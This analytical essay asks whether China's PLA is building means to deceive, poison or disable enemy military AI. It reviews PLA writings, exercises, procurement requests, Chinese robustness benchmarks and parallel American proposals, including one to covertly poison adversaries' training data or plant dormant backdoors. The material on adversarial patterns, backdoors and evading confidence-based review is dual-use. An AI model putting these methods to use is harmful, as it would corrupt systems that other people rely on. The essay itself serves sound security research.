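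Takagi asks whether the PLA overestimates AI, and the answer is mixed. PLA writers know they may be expecting too much, but they bet on AI anyway because they believe that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. Takagi gives two opposing precedents from the 1920s. The Italian general Giulio Douhet and his followers expected bombing alone to break an enemy's will, and the Second World War proved them wrong. German officers developed their theory of armoured warfare while tanks were still primitive, and it helped them defeat France in 1940, even though France had more and better tanks. An army that publishes ambitious theory before the technology works may be deluding itself or preparing well, and the articles alone don't show which.

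At RAND, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025, along with press reports and officers' statements. They found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, but "only conceptual discussions" and no publicised results on speeding up the OODA loop or getting many AI agents to work together. However, they cite a January 2026 state television report that showed researchers at the National University of Defense Technology testing swarm software on real drones, with one operator controlling more than 200.

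If the PLA is still working out how to use AI in combat, its plans for defeating an opponent's AI may be no further along. But the two can advance separately, because a team designing patterns to fool American recognition software needs computers, substitute models and a printer, and doesn't need the PLA to have connected its own sensors and weapons.

Wang and colleagues treat attacks on AI mainly as something the PLA fears. They report, for example, that Kang and Li, professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University, worried in 2025 that adversaries might attack computing centres or power plants. Singer and Graham read what is probably the same column as a plan of attack. An article on how to disable an AI system can support either reading, since a defender has to protect the same weak points that an attacker looks for. But Morris and colleagues found Kang and Li urging the PLA to disrupt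 American AI. This supports Singer and Graham on what the column recommends, but it doesn't show whether anyone acted on the recommendation.

### What the troops have practised

The best-known exercise is the decoy ambush at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia. The US Army's training command, T2COM, describes Zhurihe in *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026) as China's largest training base and a direct counterpart to the American National Training Center. According to Defense One, Blue bombarded the dummy guns at night and seemed to be succeeding until it began to move to avoid return fire. The controllers then stopped the exercise and revealed that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units.

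Blue used AI-assisted targeting, so in a sense Red fooled an AI. But Defense One doesn't report that Red computed a pattern to fool Blue's model, poisoned its data or knew which model it was. Decoys are not adversarial machine learning, and these would probably have worked just as well if human analysts had chosen Blue's targets.

An American brigade set almost the same trap in Germany in early 2025. According to The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (2025), the brigade hid its real guns and placed radio emitters beside inflatable ones. The opposing force picked up the signals, sent a drone or a scout to confirm them, and fired at the decoys three times. The brigade used radar to trace the shells back to the opposing guns, then destroyed those guns in simulated return fire. The brigade's commander, Colonel Josh Glonek, described the trap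 as electronic warfare and didn't mention AI.

This exercise makes a large gap in the use of decoys hard to believe. There may be a gap in electronic warfare, because The War Zone also reports that the US Army let its capabilities largely erode after the Soviet collapse and is still rebuilding them. Some American officers think their army should do more. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan 2025) presents deception as protection against enemies who can strike soon after detecting a target. But Singer and Graham describe only Chinese training. To establish a gap, they would have to compare how often and how well the two armies practise deception.

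Two of their other examples show the PLA learning to resist deception. In the August 2023 air force drill, drone pilots had to tell real targets from fake ones. A 2024 Chinese study proposed a way for unmanned underwater vehicles to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. Both examples suggest that the PLA expects its enemies to use decoys, but they provide little evidence about whether it is preparing to attack an enemy's model.

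Better camouflage training doesn't need AI to explain it either. On 15 January, PLA Daily (2021) reported that a squad led by Zhao Zhi in the Northern Theatre Command had failed a test in hiding its gun. The squad had used a quick-to-erect frame that a sergeant in the brigade had invented four years earlier, and it had always passed with this frame before. This time the examiners' drone took infrared pictures, which showed the gun's engine under the net. The squad experimented for a month before it passed. A new sensor was enough to change the training, without any software to interpret the pictures.

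How much an exercise proves depends on how much more likely it is if a programme exists than if it doesn't. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | programme) / P(evidence | no programme)

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the PLA has a programme to attack enemy models. If 95 per cent of armies with such a programme stage decoy ambushes, and so do 85 per cent of armies without one, the Zhurihe exercise raises the probability from 50 to only 53 per cent. A contract for software that designs adversarial camouflage would be much stronger evidence. If such a contract would become public for 30 per cent of armies with a programme and 1 per cent of those without, finding one would raise the probability from 50 to 97 per cent. Finding none after a search would lower it only to 41 per cent, because most armies with a programme would have kept the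 contract secret.

### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The closest thing to such a search is *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, then examined those concerning command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They describe no request for a way to deceive, poison or disable an enemy's AI.

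The requests closest to adversarial machine learning concern jamming and computer security. The PLA asked for AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, and for a library of algorithms for jamming radio links. It also wanted an "active cyber defense" platform that would lure intruders into decoy networks, study their habits and trace them to their origin. These are ways of attacking a signal or misleading a human hacker. Jamming could cut off data to an enemy's AI, but it would also cut off data to an enemy that used no AI.

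Several other requests were for software that could see through deception. The PLA wanted it to spot camouflaged soldiers, help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter, and recognise faces without being fooled by fakes. One request for detecting deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures and recordings of people, specified four detection models and three test datasets. The PLA also asked for systems to produce deepfakes, but Probasco and colleagues connect these with propaganda and psychological warfare, which target people.

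The absence of a request is informative but far from conclusive. The study covers only unclassified documents and largely leaves robots and autonomous vehicles for later work. Probasco and colleagues read a large subset of the requests themselves and did not count them by technique, so their account could omit a request for attacking models. The documents also end five months before Kang and Li's column appeared. Other researchers can't repeat the search because the requests are no longer online.

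A purchase request counted as AI-related only if it involved AI systems, hardware that might run them, or data. An order for decoys or heat-reflecting paint to use against enemy AI would therefore not count. Software for designing adversarial patterns would probably count, since it is itself machine learning.

Secrecy is a plausible but not entirely satisfying explanation, because the PLA's public requests were surprisingly open about other sensitive matters, including satellite tracking, cyber operations and the psychological weaknesses of particular groups. A better explanation may be that the PLA meant these requests especially for companies that had not worked with it before, often for small projects lasting three to six months. Its engineers at a state rocket academy and in army universities were already publishing work on adversarial patches and camouflage, and it would not need a public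 tender to reach them.

### What Chinese companies sell

Defense One lists Chinese products that could help deceive AI. Huaqin Technology sells camouflage that hides vehicles from radar, infrared sensors and cameras. Yangzhou Spark offers nets, coatings, smoke generators and devices that simulate a vehicle's signature. JX Gauss makes full-size inflatable radar vehicles with parts that move by remote control. Chengdu M&S Electronics has equipment that generates false targets on radar.

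Defense One describes all these products as acting on sensors. A net that hides a tank's heat conceals the tank from an analyst looking at the infrared picture as well as from software. Customers have long bought such products for reasons unrelated to AI, and companies outside China make similar ones. The War Zone shows a Czech inflatable copy of an American rocket launcher and reports that Ukraine uses convincing decoys in its war with Russia.

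Some of the electronic equipment may be for training. Balu Electronics sells simulators that create complicated jamming, which a unit could use to practise keeping its own radios working. The software that Defense One lists, including the test platform RealSafe, is marketed for protecting models. The list shows that the PLA could buy much of what an ordinary deception campaign needs, but it includes no contracts, sales figures or tests against a recognition model.

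### The same proposals in the United States

American officials were publicly discussing attacks on enemy AI six years before Kang and Li's column. In February 2019, Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* reported on a conference where Mike Kramer, who ran a technology branch at the Pentagon, called an enemy's autonomous systems an "attack surface". He wanted to attack the software as well as the vehicle that carried it.

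At the same conference Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University explained how an attacker could use the "AI stack", a diagram his colleague Andrew Moore had drawn to help people build AI systems. In the diagram, planning software depends on models of the world, which come from machine learning, which in turn needs data and computing power. Shaneman pointed out that damage to one layer would bring down the layers that relied on it. He added that a fighter jet's engine might have 5,000 sensors, each a possible entry point for false data.

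In March 2025, two months before the PLA column, Chuck de Caro, who once researched information warfare for the Pentagon, proposed a doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China in a C4ISRNET opinion article. The table compares the two American proposals with Kang and Li's.

| Proposal | Data | Algorithms | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and Shaneman, in Breaking Defense, 2019 | False readings fed in through sensors | Inputs that make a model misread what it sees, with AI to find the weak points | A layer of the stack on which the others depend |
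| De Caro, in C4ISRNET, March 2025 | Misleading online text for language models to absorb | Flaws predicted from the habits of Chinese design teams and leaders | Microwave weapons, and damage to the cooling and power of data centres |
| Kang and Li, in Defense One's account, May 2025 | Junk data, false signatures and corrupted training examples | Crafted inputs and disturbed rewards | Strikes on data centres, and electromagnetic noise |

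De Caro's ideas about data are less practical than the PLA's. He suggests giving a new fighter a name that is already common on the internet, so that Chinese searches for it return irrelevant results. He compares this to chaff, the strips of foil that the Allies dropped to confuse German radar. But an analyst who knew the aircraft's maker or shape could add those to the search, and American staff would have to use the same confusing name.

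The most detailed American proposal came from Major Aaron Conti, an army lawyer, in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (June 2025). He argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of adversaries' military AI, in peacetime as well as in war. He would do this under the American law on covert action, which requires the president to approve an operation and Congress to be notified. Conti explains in more detail than Kang and Li how an attacker could reach the data. He thinks recruiting an engineer on the other side would offer the best chance of success but carry the highest risk, and he names laboratories, universities and military contractors as other ways in. To avoid detection, he suggests introducing many small distortions over a long period, or a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears.

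Conti was a student at the army's law school and gave only his own views. De Caro wrote an opinion piece, and Kramer spoke at an industry conference. An analyst in Beijing who read these sources the way Singer and Graham read the PLA press could report that the United States had a playbook for attacking Chinese AI. The United States may well have a secret programme, but these sources are no better evidence of one than the Chinese articles are of a Chinese programme.

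Some of the American researchers who study the PLA also recommend deception. Wang and colleagues write that competitors could respond to faster Chinese kill chains by interfering with or deceiving them. Probasco and colleagues want the United States to invest in deception against Chinese surveillance.

### What Chinese writers took from America

Chinese writers often use American ideas openly. Li and Zhao organised their 2020 article on supremacy of intelligence around the OODA loop, and Zhao Xiangang developed his argument about fragile networks from the American theory of network-centric warfare. Chen's simulated air raid followed the six steps of an American targeting manual, and Chen also cited research that the US Army had helped conduct on physical attacks. Wang and colleagues quote a Chinese general, Zeng Haiqing, who describes the benefit of intelligent weapons as a shorter OODA loop.

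These borrowings concern how an army decides and strikes, and how a physical pattern can fool a model. They don't prove that the plan to attack data, algorithms and computing power together also came from the United States. Some writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample of Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020 already expected attacks on all three. Engineers in both countries describe AI in these terms, so Chinese military writers could have chosen the same targets independently.

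The Chinese version fits existing doctrine unusually well. According to Probasco and colleagues, the Pentagon sees "system destruction warfare", which means paralysing an enemy's operation system, as probably the main theory behind China's way of war. An officer trained in this theory needs only to add AI to the list of targets. This makes it more plausible that the PLA would adopt counter-AI warfare, but not that it already has.

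### Taiwan and Australia

Weaker states have their own reasons to attack an opponent's AI, and for Taiwan the opponent is the PLA. In a June 2026 article in the Taiwanese naval journal, Chang, a retired army colonel, worries about Chinese wargaming software. One program, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Prophet, beat experienced staff officers in a 2017 contest. Its makers say it can use past data and patterns of behaviour to estimate where hidden units are, even when jamming blocks the sensors. Taiwan's navy plans to preserve its ships by hiding and moving them, which would be less useful if software could work out where they had gone.

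Chang therefore wants electronic warfare equipment that produces false heat, sound and radio signals consistent enough to be believed. He also wants ships and missile vehicles to have camouflage that changes with their surroundings. He expects contradictory data to make the Chinese software "overfit" or misjudge. An overfitted model has learned its training examples too closely to cope with new ones. False signals in battle could therefore cause overfitting only if the PLA retrained the model on them, though they could cause a misjudgement immediately.

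Another of the programs he describes, Battle Skull II, used decoy tactics in a 2020 Chinese wargaming contest to make the other side waste ammunition. If the PLA can carry this over from games to real forces, software might one day choose where to place decoys as well as be fooled by them.

An Australian essay in The Forge, a defence website, makes the weaker side's case more bluntly, arguing that Australia cannot match the great powers' spending and should concentrate on breaking their AI. It proposes two methods that need no new technology. In a "Data Desert", Australian forces would use jamming, false signals and silence to deprive an enemy's AI of useful data, and would remove doctrine and other revealing material from the internet. "Inverse Logic" means behaving in ways that are improbable according to the enemy's models, such as flying drones like a flock of birds. PLA commentators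 also advise unexpected manoeuvres.

The essay also places the United States and Britain in a defensive school, and China and Russia in an offensive one that favours poisoning data, stealing models and sabotaging algorithms before a war. Kramer, de Caro and Conti don't fit this division, and neither do the Chinese specialists who fear for the PLA's own systems. The American and Chinese governments may still differ in what they fund. The public American programmes that Defense One names, such as DARPA's GARD and the intelligence agencies' TrojAI, are for protecting models and finding backdoors. But governments have more reason to hide offensive research than defensive research.

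### From commentary to doctrine

Neither Defense One nor the studies from RAND and CSET report a Chinese manual, budget line, unit or fielded system for attacking the models in an enemy's AI, any of which would be better evidence of a real programme than another column on the subject.

A manual would set out when commanders should attack an enemy's AI, who gives the order and how to judge the result. It would have to come from a body with authority over training or operations, and it might well be secret. A standard term would be a smaller step in the same direction, since officers need an agreed name for anything they write orders about. The report on the PLA's new glossary in November 2026 mentioned no such term.

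The purchase that would be the strongest evidence of a real programme is a test collection of foreign military systems, or of models built to behave like them, along with software to design attacks against them. An order for camouflage would be stronger evidence if it required the supplier to show a given attack success rate against recognition software, as well as meet the usual limits on heat and radar reflection.

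A unit assigned to attack an opponent's AI would need people who collect information about foreign models, engineers who design attacks, and a way to get the results to troops in the field. The PLA reorganised its information forces in April 2024, when it created the Information Support Force to run its networks. Wang and colleagues report that the force's new university offers ten subjects, including big data, intelligent vision and the electromagnetic spectrum. Graduates in those subjects could work on attacking AI or, equally, on keeping the PLA's own networks running. Existing electronic warfare or cyber units might also take on the task without changing their names, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

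A fielded system could be the easiest of the four to see but the hardest to interpret. Photographs might show the same odd pattern on many vehicles, but armies also paint vehicles to confuse people. Researchers could reproduce the pattern and test it against recognition models alongside ordinary camouflage of the same size and colours. If it fooled the models much more often than the ordinary camouflage did, it was probably designed to. Poisoned data and backdoors would leave nothing to photograph, so an outsider would depend on a leak, a defector or the victim discovering the attack.

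## What Chinese robustness platforms measure, and whether offensive aims shape it

An engineer designing patterns to fool a foreign recognition system needs software that runs attacks on models and counts how many succeed. By 2021, researchers at Tsinghua and Beihang universities in Beijing had publicly released such software for testing robustness. An army could use these robustness platforms to find weak points in its own models or to rehearse attacks on someone else's. The scores, attacks and test images the designers chose give some indication of which use they had in mind.

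### Several scores for one result

Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel 540 of those 900. The attack success rate is 540/900, or 60 per cent. The model still labels 360 images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 360/1,000, or 36 per cent. If the attack doesn't alter the 100 images that the model had already mislabelled, the two scores are related by

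robust accuracy = accuracy without attack × (1 − attack success rate)

which here gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) used the same definitions in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, the paper behind Tsinghua's platform, except that for targeted attacks they divided by all 1,000 images instead of the 900. An attack that made the model label 90 images "lorry", as planned, would then score 9 per cent rather than 10.

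Other researchers would report the same experiment differently. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *RobustART*, subtract the attack success rate from one, which gives 40 per cent. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, print a formula for white-box attacks that counts every attacked image the model gets wrong, including the 100 it got wrong before the attack, which gives 64 per cent. They call this score "adversarial accuracy", although their results evidently give the share of images the model gets right.

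The choice of score can change how two models compare. Suppose a second model labels only 500 of the 1,000 images correctly, and the attack flips 100 of them. The attack success rate is 20 per cent, so the model scores 80 per cent on RobustART's measure, twice the first model's score. Its robust accuracy is 40 per cent, barely above the first model's 36. An army that picked the second model for its score of 80 would have a recogniser that mislabels half the images even without an attack.

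### What an attacker and a defender need to know

An attacker who can't inspect the enemy's model needs to know how often attacks developed on one model work on another, and how often they still work when printed. If he wants the model to classify a tank as a lorry, he needs the success rate for that specific error, and an average over all possible false labels is of little use.

A defender can test his own model directly, but he doesn't know which attack the enemy will choose, so he needs to know the worst case. Suppose a second attack on the first model flips 300 of the 900 images, including 200 that the first attack failed to flip. Together the two attacks flip 740 images and leave 160 correct, so the worst-case robust accuracy is 16 per cent. An attacker who has already painted his vehicles with the first pattern can't switch to the second wherever the first fails, so the relevant figure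 for him is still the first attack's 60 per cent success rate.

The defender also needs to know how many attacks he would notice. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of the 540 images that the first attack flips, so that 27 get through. A subtler attack might flip 450 images, but if the detector catches 20 per cent of those, 360 get through. The first attack has the higher success rate, 60 per cent against 50, but the subtler one causes about 13 times as many undetected errors.

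Neither attack success nor robust accuracy measures how long a defender needs to repair or replace a model after a successful attack.

### Tsinghua's benchmark and RealSafe

Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 models. Eight of the models classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten everyday classes, and eight used ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The platform is called ARES, short for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety, according to Dong's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (2021). Dong counts five white-box attacks, four that rely on transfer, four that query the target for its probabilities and two that use only its chosen label. Three methods appear in both the white-box and transfer groups, so the 15 attacks use 12 different algorithms.

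The benchmark's main contribution is to replace single scores with curves, such as one showing how accuracy falls as the attacker makes larger changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, a defence called TRADES did better than another, PGD-AT, when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 5 per cent of the full brightness range, but PGD-AT did better at 15 per cent. Testing at only one of these settings would have given a misleading ranking.

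The other curve shows how accuracy falls as the attacker takes more steps or sends more queries. If one model fails after 10 steps and another after 100, the second is harder to break, even though both end at zero accuracy. The owner of an online service could use this curve to decide how many queries to allow each customer. The curve is less useful to an attacker facing a drone, because a drone doesn't answer queries.

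Much of Dong's other work would interest an attacker. Two chapters of the thesis present ways to improve transfer. One method roughly doubled the success of transfer attacks by keeping part of the direction of earlier steps as it searches for an adversarial example, which makes it less likely to settle on one that fools only a single model. The other computes its changes over many slightly shifted copies of a picture. Combined with an earlier technique, it fooled eight defended models 82 per cent of the time. Another chapter describes an attack on face recognition that needs only yes-or-no answers and worked on a commercial Tencent service.

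Dong gives defensive reasons for this work. Attacks reveal weaknesses before a system goes into use, and adversarial training, which Dong found to be the most effective defence, needs adversarial examples as training data. The thesis's introduction lists military AI, along with finance and self-driving cars, among the high-risk uses that more robust models would make safer.

The benchmark also leaves out much of what a military attacker would want. Dong postpones physical attacks to future work because they are hard to reproduce under changing conditions. The benchmark limits how much an attacker may change an image, which makes sense for an edited file but not for a vehicle that a crew can paint any colour. It also picks the false label for each targeted attack at random, so its results average easy and hard disguises together. The difference between them mattered in the Adv-Camou tests.

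Tsinghua's later benchmark went further in measuring ordinary reliability. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) introduces ARES-Bench, which adds natural changes in the images because earlier benchmarks had rarely studied these together with attacks. The paper also notes a disagreement about transformers, a newer type of network. Tang and colleagues found them more robust to attacks than the older convolutional networks, while another 2021 study found no advantage.

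RealSafe is harder to assess because the name seems to refer to two related things. Tang and colleagues use it for Tsinghua's benchmark, which has 15 attacks and 16 defences. It is also the name of a commercial test platform from the company RealAI, whose Zihao Xiao co-authored the benchmark paper. The product may have grown out of the same software, but the paper doesn't show which attacks or scores RealAI offers customers. RealAI presents itself as a safety company. Sun (2024), in *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*, describes another of its products, which warns people about faked faces in video calls and AI-generated content on web pages. Sun mentions no military customers, but a report on a product launch probably wouldn't mention them.

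### Beihang's two platforms

Beihang is one of China's main universities for aerospace and defence research, so a military link is more plausible there than at most universities. However, RobustART also has co-authors from Berkeley, Johns Hopkins, Oxford and the Chinese company SenseTime. People trying to give the PLA a secret advantage would be unlikely to choose these partners or publish the software, although the PLA can use it like anyone else.

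Tang and colleagues studied which designs and training methods make a model robust. They tested 49 well-known network designs and more than 1,200 software-generated ones on ImageNet. They used nine attacks, each at three strengths, and reported a worst-case score across attacks, which is what a defender needs. They also measured the effects of natural disturbances and "system noise", such as small differences in how software decodes or resizes a picture.

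In tests of comparable models, transformers resisted adversarial noise better than convolutional networks, while convolutional networks coped better with natural and system noise. A defender could use this result to choose a design, and an attacker who knew the design could use it to estimate an attack's chance of success. Tang and colleagues classify adversarial noise as infrequent and natural and system noise as frequent. That is reasonable for a self-driving car, but adversarial noise may be frequent in war because the enemy decides how often to attack.

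Guo and colleagues built a broader platform with 15 attacks, 19 natural disturbances such as snow and blur, ten defences and 23 scores. They tested it on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They name self-driving cars, automatic checkouts and interactive robots as uses.

Some of the scores are useful only for testing. One divides the normal output range of each neuron, a unit of the network, into 100 sections and counts how many the test images reach. Testers want to reach as many as possible because a fault may go undetected in a section that no image has reached, but an attacker who already has an input that works has little reason to measure this.

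Other scores are equally useful to both sides. One measures how confident a model is when an attack has fooled it. Suppose an army has an analyst check every identification made with less than 80 per cent confidence. If an attack makes the model misidentify 540 images, and the model is at least 80 per cent confident about 400 of them, the analyst sees only the other 140. The defender can use this figure to set a safer threshold, and the attacker can use it to choose a pattern that avoids review. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, writing that researchers can develop new attacks or defences by strengthening or weakening the features that their scores measure.

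Their view of transfer is evidence against an offensive purpose. They built adversarial examples on one model, Inception-V3, and tested them on versions of another, ResNet-50. The table compares the ImageNet accuracy of two of the ResNet-50 versions under this attack and under a white-box attack of the same type.

| How the model was trained | No attack | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
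| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial training | 74.2% | 5.5% | 26.6% |

The ordinary model looked far safer in the transfer test than the one trained to resist attacks, but the white-box attack defeated the ordinary model completely. Guo and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks may be a poor indicator of robustness, especially on large image datasets. That conclusion reflects a defender's priorities, since an attacker who can't inspect the target model would be more interested in the transfer results, where the attack made the ordinary model mislabel only about 14 per cent of the images it had labelled correctly.

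The authors include Beihang computer scientists, a member of the university's Institute of Unmanned System, and researchers from the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Another author belongs to the National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation, whose operator the paper doesn't identify. These affiliations make a connection with military work conceivable, but they don't show that a military customer asked for any of the 23 scores. The standards institute's participation would fit an effort to set rules for civilian industry just as well.

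| Platform | Attacks | Main scores | Test images | Defence link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's ARES | 15, none of them physical | Curves of accuracy and attack success | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | No military institution among the 2019 paper's authors |
| RobustART | 9, plus natural and system noise | One minus attack success, and a worst case | ImageNet | Beihang's defence research |
| Guo and colleagues' platform | 15, plus 19 natural disturbances | 23, including confidence and coverage | CIFAR-10, SVHN, ImageNet | Beihang's defence research, and a simulation laboratory with an unnamed operator |

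None of these test collections consists of radar or aerial images. The rocket academy's patch study used military images, but it tested a particular attack rather than presenting a general platform.

### Similar catalogues outside China

Platforms shaped by offensive aims would probably include many attacks and give less attention to detecting attacks or recovering from them, and the Chinese platforms fit this description fairly well. Dong's thesis adds some support, because three of its five main research chapters are about making black-box attacks more effective.

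But researchers trying to protect models also need strong attacks. Dong and colleagues cite defensive distillation, a training method that seemed to make models robust until other researchers defeated it with a stronger attack. A defence tested only against weak attacks may be useless, so anyone who wants reliable results collects the strongest attacks available.

Researchers in Europe and the United States work similarly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks more than 120 models by how they perform under common disturbances and under AutoAttack, a combination of white-box and black-box attacks. Like the Chinese benchmarks, it tests how well models classify ordinary images and limits how far an attacker may change them. Researchers even use attack success to check other measures of robustness. *ROBY* (2020) proposes scores based on a model's decision boundaries,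 where its answer changes from one label to another, and checks these scores against attack success rates on three datasets.

Critics find similar faults in Western tests. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research centres in Germany argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that AutoAttack at its usual setting makes unrealistically large changes to images, which even simple detectors notice nearly every time. Other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. They also found that results on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, do not carry over well to larger ones.

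Guo and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Under AutoAttack, their best defence on CIFAR-10 kept 50.3 per cent robust accuracy, while the best on ImageNet kept 1.5 per cent. An army that bought a defence because of its CIFAR-10 score could find that it hardly worked on the larger images from a reconnaissance drone.

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) is a useful comparison because it had a military sponsor and a stated defensive aim. Researchers in the programme released Armory, software that runs attacks against defended models and scores the results. GARD also helped fund IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Dong lists among the existing platforms. Like ARES, the toolbox is a large collection of attacks and defences.

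A defensive programme can produce a catalogue of attacks that might look suspicious if it came from China. An American unit that wanted to attack Chinese models could also start with the same toolbox. The number of attacks in a platform is therefore poor evidence of its purpose.

### Recovery and realistic tests

Some Chinese researchers want platforms to measure more of what a defender needs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, review Chinese and foreign research and divide resilience into four abilities: working through noise and changing conditions (robustness), detecting and blocking deliberate attacks (defence), recovering from failure (recovery), and learning from failure to improve (adaptation, which they call "evolvability").

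Li and colleagues find that researchers have concentrated on robustness during training and defence after deployment, and have neglected recovery and adaptation. Many recovery methods need clean data or a second model, which makes them hard to use quickly. To remove a backdoor, for example, engineers may feed the model clean images and delete the neurons that these images barely activate. A unit in the field might not have any images it could trust to be clean.

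Recovery time can matter more than attack success. Suppose two recognisers each label 90 per cent of images correctly before an attack. The attack cuts the first one's accuracy to 36 per cent, and its users need 24 hours to notice and repair the damage. It cuts the second one's accuracy to 20 per cent, but its users restore it after two hours. Over the 24 hours, the first averages 36 per cent accuracy and the second about 84 per cent ((2 × 20 + 22 × 90)/24). Yet the first would look more robust if judged by attack success rate, which is 60 per cent for the first and 78 per cent for the second.

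The review also criticises current tests. Most use scores such as accuracy and attack success, which Li and colleagues consider suitable only for the laboratory and for one kind of resilience at a time. Laboratories can't easily reproduce a sudden equipment failure, data distorted by a natural disaster, or a model disabled by hackers. Li and colleagues want shared, repeatable tests that combine such events and include simulated attackers who change their methods. They also want to measure how much effort each training method takes, because some robust methods take more than ten times as much as ordinary training.

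Li and colleagues blame the neglect of recovery on a lack of overall planning and uneven investment, though it is also consistent with offensive aims. They describe defence against attacks as one of the better-studied areas, and suggest realistic tests in finance, medicine, transport and industrial control. They come closest to a military subject with a passing mention of "cognitive confrontation" (认知对抗), a term for contests over what people think and believe, which they list alongside network security and financial fraud.

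If the PLA accepts new models based on similar tests, this gap endangers its own forces. Its engineers might know how a recogniser responds to tiny changes in stored pictures without knowing how soon a unit would notice that decoys had fooled the recogniser. PLA writers who worry about their own AI have proposed exercises with deception, which could supply some of the missing evidence if instructors recorded how long units took to detect and fix the problem.

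### From dual use to proof of military demand

ARES takes a model, a set of images, an attack and a limit on how much the attack can change the images. It alters the images and counts the model's mistakes on them. A defender can retrain the model on the altered images, and an attacker can study them to learn what fools it.

A public platform would save engineers programming time in preparing a battlefield attack, but it would not supply the parts that are hardest to obtain: substitute models that resemble the enemy's, aerial or radar images of the vehicles they want to hide, and outdoor trials of the printed pattern.

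Neither the papers on the Chinese platforms nor the 2026 review shows that a military customer chose a score, an attack or a set of test images. The claim that offensive aims shaped the platforms is an inference from their dual use. The evidence so far better fits ordinary research practice, since foreign benchmarks share many of the platforms' features, and Guo and colleagues play down the transfer scores that an attacker would value most.

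A PLA contract or technical specification could change this assessment if it required a platform to report, for example, how often physical patterns fool foreign detectors they were not developed on, or how often tanks pass as civilian lorries in aerial images. PLA requests can be that precise, as the one for deepfake detection was. A specification that covered only attack warnings, fast recovery and worst-case accuracy on Chinese models would also show military demand, but for defence.

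An acknowledgement of military funding would be weaker evidence, because a sponsor can pay for research without choosing its scores. A specification would also be less convincing if the PLA issued it after the platform appeared, because the PLA might have adopted scores that civilian researchers were already using.

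## Deception, miscalculation and escalation

In a crisis, officers who merely suspect that an opponent has tampered with their AI may distrust a correct warning, or fire early because they expect their software to fail soon. Such misjudgements can start an escalation, in which a conflict grows beyond what either side intended. Chinese writers disagree about whether military AI makes these misjudgements more likely.

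### Chinese views on striking first

Some writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample expected AI to favour the side that strikes first, because faster sensing and decision-making would let that side hit before the enemy could react. One called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. Another pointed out that autonomous weapons can hide over a wide area and then attack together. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA might try to move first in a conflict with the United States, partly because its strategy of "active defense" allows first strikes and possibly pre-emption.

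Some writers in the sample also thought cheap robotic weapons would make war more likely by lowering its cost. Others disagreed. They expected states to restrain AI-enabled weapons because they saw their destructive power as comparable to that of nuclear weapons.

In a May 2020 column in PLA Daily, Xu and Yang described how the pressure to strike first could arise. On a fully automated battlefield, AI would lock on to targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as the fighting started, and would quickly plan precise strikes on them. Each side would fear having very little time to respond, and so would lean towards attacking first. Xu and Yang thought this put strategic stability at great risk, and that a misjudgement by a machine with authority over strategic decisions could be devastating. They warned that these risks should be controlled and did not advise China to strike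 first.

These writers were discussing military AI in general. Attacks on AI could increase the pressure, because a side that relies on speed gains more if it can also slow its enemy. They could also reduce it, because a commander who doubts his own software can't count on a fast opening strike.

### Attacks that stop working

The enemy could retrain its software at any time, so an attacker who waits may lose the use of a pattern it has worked to develop. If war seems likely anyway, this gives the attacker a reason to start it while the pattern still works.

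A simple calculation shows how strong the reason is. Let C be the cost of a war to the attacker, g the amount a working trick would save, s the chance that the trick still works after a delay, and p the chance that war comes anyway. Attacking now is cheaper than waiting only if

p > (C − g) / (C − gs)

Suppose a war would do the attacker 100 points of harm, the trick would reduce that by 20, and the enemy has a 10 per cent chance each week of installing an update that defeats the trick. The chance that the trick still works after four weeks, s, is then about 0.66. The attacker should strike now only if he puts the chance of war above 92 per cent. If the trick reduced the harm by 60 points, the threshold would fall to 66 per cent.

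Few commanders have good grounds to expect such a large saving from a pattern they have never tried on the real target. The danger is that a commander will expect it anyway because he believes the laboratory figures. When researchers tested published attacks on traffic-sign software against commercial cars, the attacks nearly always failed.

In a minor crisis, the short useful life of an adversarial pattern is more likely to encourage restraint. An army that revealed its best pattern in a skirmish over a reef might find that it no longer worked in a war over Taiwan. It would do better to save the pattern for the start of a major war. Saving it would make the war's opening more violent but have little effect on the skirmish.

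### Probing and poisoning in peacetime

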